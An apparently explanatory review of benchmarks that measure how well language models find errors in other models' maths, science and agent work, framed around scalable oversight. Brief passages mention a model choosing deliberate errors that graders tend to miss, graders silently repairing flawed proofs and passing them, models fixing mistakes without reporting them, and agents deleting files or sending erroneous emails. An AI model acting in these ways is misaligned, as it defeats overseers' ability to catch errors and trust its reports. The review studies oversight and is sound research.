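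Inability to solve the problems can't fully explain the models' low grading scores. Llama-3.1-70B solved 95.1% of GSM8K problems in tests by Srivastava and colleagues but scored only 40.6 on MR-GSM8K, although MR-GSM8K's reversed questions may be harder than the originals. In MR-Ben, Mistral-Large graded worse than DeepSeek-V2 (21.3 against 30.2) despite a higher score on MMLU (81.2% against 78.5%). Comparing a model's grading of each solution with its own answer to the same question would test the explanation directly, but neither benchmark paper reports this comparison.

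The models seem to have failed for different reasons. The maths-tuned models scored near zero mostly because they didn't follow the required answer format, and Llama3-70B did poorly on MR-Ben largely because it tended to accept solutions as correct. GPT-4-Turbo had trouble finding the error even when it knew there was one. Slow reasoning could help with that, but the experiments don't distinguish its effect from that of better subject knowledge.

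### Public labels and memorisation

Zeng and colleagues claim that their method is robust against data contamination, citing their results across many models. In their ICLR 2025 slides, they say it also resists memorisation. MetaMath-70B and WizardMath-7B had trained on GSM8K data and variations of it, yet both scored about zero, so familiarity with GSM8K is not enough to do well. But these models failed mainly because they didn't follow the grading instructions, so their scores are weak evidence about what a more flexible model could do with memorised answers.

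A more serious problem is that the grading labels are public. If a model was trained on them, it could reproduce the verdict, the step number and the explanation without checking the solution. Neither paper tests for this. Annotators could label new solutions to the same questions to see whether a model's score falls.

Zeng and colleagues concede part of this point. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it, and accept that developers could optimise for grading as for any other test. They argue that overfitting is harder here because a grader must understand a wide range of possible errors. That may be true of grading in general, but MR-GSM8K contains a fixed set of 1,571 incorrect solutions, which a model can memorise.

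Srivastava and colleagues argue that their results are free of contamination because the benchmarks came out after many of the models they tested. They date all of their robustness benchmarks to after June 2024, but MR-GSM8K appeared nine months before Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. Qwen2.5 could therefore have trained on the labels, though the dates don't show that it did.

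### Scores since 2024

In the 2025 study by Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B had the best score on MR-GSM8K, 55.6. They say this surpasses GPT-4-Turbo, based on its score of 53.0 with three worked examples. The lead is too small to mean much, especially since a different model judged the explanations. In the same study, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.6 points higher than the original on MR-GSM8K and 3.2 points lower on MR-Ben. Compression is unlikely to improve grading, so differences of this size may be noise.

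Qwen2.5-32B did much worse on MR-Ben, scoring 21.4, about half the 43.2 that GPT-4-Turbo scored in the original experiments. Qwen2.5-32B may be better at grade-school mathematics than at other subjects, or its training data may have included MR-GSM8K. The two teams may also have tested under different conditions, since the older Qwen2-72B scored 33.3 in the original experiments.

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used MR-Ben to test process reward models. These models output only numbers, so they ignored explanations and used the F1 score from ProcessBench, which is not comparable with an MR-Score. They also left out coding. Their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 37.2 across six subjects, ranging from 28.1 in logic to 44.4 in mathematics. It was trained on PRM800K and on planning puzzles in which a program can check every move. The same model trained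 without the puzzles averaged 28.1.

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on either benchmark. The ICLR slides describe the method as far from saturated, which was reasonable when the top score on MR-GSM8K was 70.7, but the tables from 2024 don't show whether that is still true.

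## What the scores say about using models to check other models

If AI systems do more work than people can check, or work that people can't follow, other models will have to help find the errors. MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben directly measure how well models do this. They also require explanations of the errors, which are useful because someone who would never have found a mistake may be able to confirm it once a grader has pointed it out.

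Zeng and colleagues present their benchmarks mainly as tests of reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that approach or exceed human ability.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to math problems. Of these, 400 are for problems from GSM8K, 1,000 for problems from MATH, and 2,000 for harder problems from two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

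The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Annotators found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. These figures support the case for grading steps better than MR-GSM8K could, because it has only grade-school problems, where checking the final answer catches nearly everything. On the hardest problems, checking only the final answer would pass a great deal of bad reasoning.

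Zheng and colleagues compared process reward models with general language models prompted to act as critics. The table gives some of the results. The two middle columns cover only the MATH problems, and the F1 score is the average over all four sets.

| Grader | Type | Right step in flawed solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 83.5 | 95.1 | 87.9 |
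| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 78.1 | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 54.4 | 76.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 48.0 | 90.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 43.8 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 18.0 | 82.0 | 31.5 |

The best prompted models clearly outscored the process reward models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how developers usually train process reward models. Developers often estimate a step's quality from how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer, instead of asking people to label the step. These estimates can be misleading because models often reach right answers through wrong steps. The strongest process reward model in the table was trained on PRM800K, which has human labels.

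The comparison reflects the particular models more than the two types of grader, because the process reward models were all small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an F1 of 19.9 when prompted to grade and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. Larger process reward models have since caught up with many prompted models on these problems. *LSR-Ben* reports ProcessBench scores of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and 84.4 for Google's Gemini-3.8-flash with extended reasoning.

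Gemini-3.8-flash's score of 84.4 is still below o1-mini's from 2024. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the prompts may have differed, or debatable labels may limit how high a model can score. In either case, ProcessBench is no longer a good way to rank the strongest graders.

ProcessBench also helps explain the false alarms in MR-GSM8K. Its prompt, unlike MR-GSM8K's, doesn't suggest that the solution is wrong, yet Llama3-8B accepted only 7.8% of the correct GSM8K solutions, not much more than the 3.2% in MR-GSM8K. Llama3-70B accepted 96.9%, compared with 67.6% in MR-GSM8K. MR-GSM8K's prompt may therefore have affected the larger model, but the smaller one seems to reject nearly everything with either prompt.

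### Mistakes by stronger models

The solutions in MR-GSM8K came from a much weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo or o1-preview, but oversight has to work when the model being checked is at least as capable as the grader. The mistakes in MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben were also unintentional, most of the solutions were short, and the questions had known answers. Each of these conditions probably makes the graders look better than they would in real use.

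A grader's accuracy depends partly on the strength of the model that wrote the solution. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested many graders on solutions by many models in three domains, and nearly all the graders caught fewer errors as the models writing the solutions became more capable. Weaker models tended to make surface mistakes that are easy to notice, such as self-contradictions. Graders also wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions when a stronger model had written them.

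*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on mistakes by some of the strongest models of the time. It rates the questions in MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben as "easy" and the models that wrote the solutions as "weak". For the new benchmark, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of their solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a grader can't simply compare the result with a memorised one.

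Scores fell sharply from those on ProcessBench. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker graders marked almost every step as correct. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7, or 75.7 when it labelled every step and the first one it marked wrong counted as its answer.

Of the three models whose solutions were checked, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest, and its mistakes were the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself. A model that checks its own work may therefore miss the errors that most need catching, although GPT-5's result suggests that Gemini's errors were hard for other models to catch too.

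Hard2Verify largely closes two of the gaps, since strong models wrote its solutions and most of its problems have no short answer to look up. It doesn't cover deliberate errors, and neither do the other benchmarks discussed here, whose mistakes all arose while a model was trying to solve the task. A model making deliberate errors could choose ones that graders tend to miss, so the rates at which graders catch accidental mistakes may not apply to deliberate ones.

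All these benchmarks are also limited to work that people could judge, because people supplied the labels. Better data can't easily remove that limit. Zheng and colleagues had doctoral-level annotators, but the annotators hesitated so much on Olympiad problems that the team gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of all the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded cases may have been beyond the annotators. People would most need a model's help with those cases, and nobody knows how well the models would have graded them.

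### When most solutions are correct

About half of the solutions in MR-GSM8K are incorrect, but a system that people rely on would usually be right much more often. Neither benchmark paper estimates how well graders would check such a system, but we can do so by assuming that 95% of its solutions are correct and that graders keep their zero-shot acceptance and rejection rates from MR-GSM8K.

GPT-4-Turbo rejects 30.5% of correct solutions and 91.8% of incorrect ones. If 50 out of 1,000 solutions were incorrect, it would reject about 290 correct solutions and 46 incorrect ones.

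| Grader | Real errors rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46 | 290 | 14% | 4 |
| o1-preview | 48 | 102 | 32% | 2 |

In MR-GSM8K itself, 77% of the solutions GPT-4-Turbo rejected were actually wrong. The share is lower in the example because there are far fewer wrong solutions to find and far more correct ones to reject by mistake, not because the grader is worse. For even half of the solutions o1-preview rejects to be wrong, it would have to accept about 95% of correct solutions instead of 89.3%.

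A grader like this could still save a lot of work. Someone who read only the 150 solutions that o1-preview rejected would see 48 of the 50 errors. But that person must be able to tell the real errors from the false alarms, and the argument for using models as graders began with work that people can't check. Each false alarm also comes with an explanation of a mistake that isn't there, and refuting it may take longer than reading a correct solution.

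False alarms do more damage when nobody reviews the rejections. A system that used GPT-4-Turbo to check solutions and automatically sent rejected ones back for revision would return about six correct solutions for every faulty one. When people do review the rejections, they may stop taking the warnings seriously if most turn out to be baseless. This problem is largely not visible in MR-Score.

The example assumes that the rates stay fixed, which is unlikely. The results in *Variation in Verification* suggest that if a stronger model wrote the solutions, it would probably cause fewer false alarms but make errors that are harder to catch. The percentages illustrate how much the share of errors matters and are not a forecast for any current system.

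### Proofs, science and tool use

Newer graders still accept incorrect solutions and reject correct ones when the work is harder. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models without reference solutions on three sets of Olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and people had graded. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a model accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones.

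Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini accepted correct proofs and rejected flawed ones at the same 87.7% rate, and 95% of the proofs were correct, only about 27% of the proofs it rejected would be flawed. Small models changed their verdicts more often than larger ones when asked about the same proof three times.

One of the three prompts required a strict check of every step, and it made models reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell the most, by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that models checking a proof line by line may miss how a later part resolves an apparent problem. MR-GSM8K also requires models to check each step, so some of their false alarms there could have the same cause.

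Models also accepted flawed proofs, sometimes because they repaired them without mentioning it. One proof left out part of a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, invented the missing justification and passed the proof instead of treating the gap as an error. At other times, models repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it.

Naik and colleagues made use of this habit by telling the grader to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed a repair. This was one of 12 prompts that an AI coding agent developed for finding errors. With all 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The count of 137 is less reliable than it sounds, because GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether its own findings matched them. The team inspected only 15 of the descriptions.

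A useful grader has to accept correct proofs as well as find errors. Nearly every error was caught by at least one of 12 prompts, but some of those prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The team therefore built a second set of prompts to balance missed errors against wrongly rejected proofs. This set produces 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and a proof is accepted if at least eight are favourable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%, measured against human grades. When a claim can be stated in a formal language, a computer can check the proof, so no model grader is needed.

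Results in mathematics don't carry over well to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* contains 3,595 solutions in science and logic, with an average of 13.7 steps. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 83.4 on ProcessBench without extended reasoning but averaged 63.8 on the nine subjects in LSR-Ben. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped much further, from 78.3 to 37.4.

LSR-Ben concludes that prompted models report too many errors and process reward models too few, but this is true only relative to each other. On flawed solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 52.7% of the time and objected to an earlier, valid step 22.7% of the time. The four best prompted models missed the first error 26.6% of the time and objected too early 28.6% of the time. Both types were generally less accurate on flawed solutions than on correct ones. An overseer could combine them, but the comparison doesn't show that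 their mistakes would cancel out.

Checking an AI agent raises a further problem, because its mistakes can have effects outside the text. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of deleting essential files and sending erroneous emails. The benchmark contains 1,000 records of agents using tools such as web search and command lines. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. If a mistake affected later steps, they labelled those steps harmful too, until the agent corrected it.

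The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first harmful step, or its absence, in only 65.8% of the records. Fan and colleagues conclude that finding the first harmful step is harder than judging steps in general. Part of the gap arises because one wrong label barely lowers the share of steps labelled correctly, while a single false alarm early in a record makes the grader misplace the first harmful step. The 65.8% figure is more relevant to an overseer who wants to stop an agent before it does damage, since that requires finding the first harmful step.

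The two strongest graders that Fan and colleagues examined in detail labeled too many steps helpful. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that finds nothing, because their value often becomes clear only later. The records they graded are closer to real agents' work than GSM8K solutions are, but they are still fairly short, averaging about 13 to 16 steps even in the set with the longest records.

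### Does better reasoning make better graders?

The o1 results suggested that models find errors better as their reasoning improves. If that is right, graders should improve along with the systems they check. Alternatively, finding errors may be a separate weakness, which could persist in models that are excellent at solving problems.

Newer experiments support the first view more directly than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4-Turbo, because they vary the amount of reasoning within one model. In Hard2Verify, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score for judging steps rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B barely helped, so the benefit seems to come from longer reasoning and not just from more computation. Extended reasoning also raised each of the seven tested models' average score on LSR-Ben, with gains from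 0.6 points for Gemini-3.8-flash to 8.8 for GPT-5.5. In AgentProcessBench, however, GPT-5.2 was slightly worse at finding the first error with extended reasoning than without it.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions, with more hopeful results. Each model usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. They take this as a sign that a grader may not need to be as strong as the model that wrote the solution.

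But a grader needs little skill at finding errors to beat the solving rate. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a grader that calls every step correct judges 60% of them correctly. A grader that catches slightly more errors than it raises false alarms does better than that. The result shows that the graders have some ability to find errors, but not that checking is easy enough for a weaker model to oversee a stronger one.

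The proof study is the best evidence for a separate weakness, which is that models can fail to use all of their ability to find errors. Better prompts helped the small models approach the larger ones without any new training, so the small models must have had more of this ability than they normally used. A grader that silently repairs a proof instead of reporting the error has the same problem.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found something similar in models' own reasoning. They inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the models continue. On GSM8K problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning stayed wrong, and openly corrected the mistake in less than 6%. A model can therefore recover from an error without reporting it, which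 is little help to someone who needs errors reported.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When their reasoning on the original GSM8K problems was wrong, they reached the right final answer only about 7 to 11% of the time, calculated from Phan and colleagues' figures. The contrast with inserted mistakes may simply reflect difficulty, because the inserted mistakes were mostly in problems the models could solve, while their own were in problems they found hard. That would fit the view that a model must be able to solve a problem to reliably find errors in a solution.

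The results suggest that a model's reasoning ability limits which errors it can find, while its prompt and habits affect how many of those it reports. Better prompts can therefore help, but they are unlikely to make up for a large difference in ability between the grader and the model that wrote the solution. Progress in reasoning does not guarantee better oversight either, because it also makes the errors that remain in solutions harder to find. Testing whether graders are keeping up would require pairing graders with solvers of the same generation and comparing the share of errors caught across generations.
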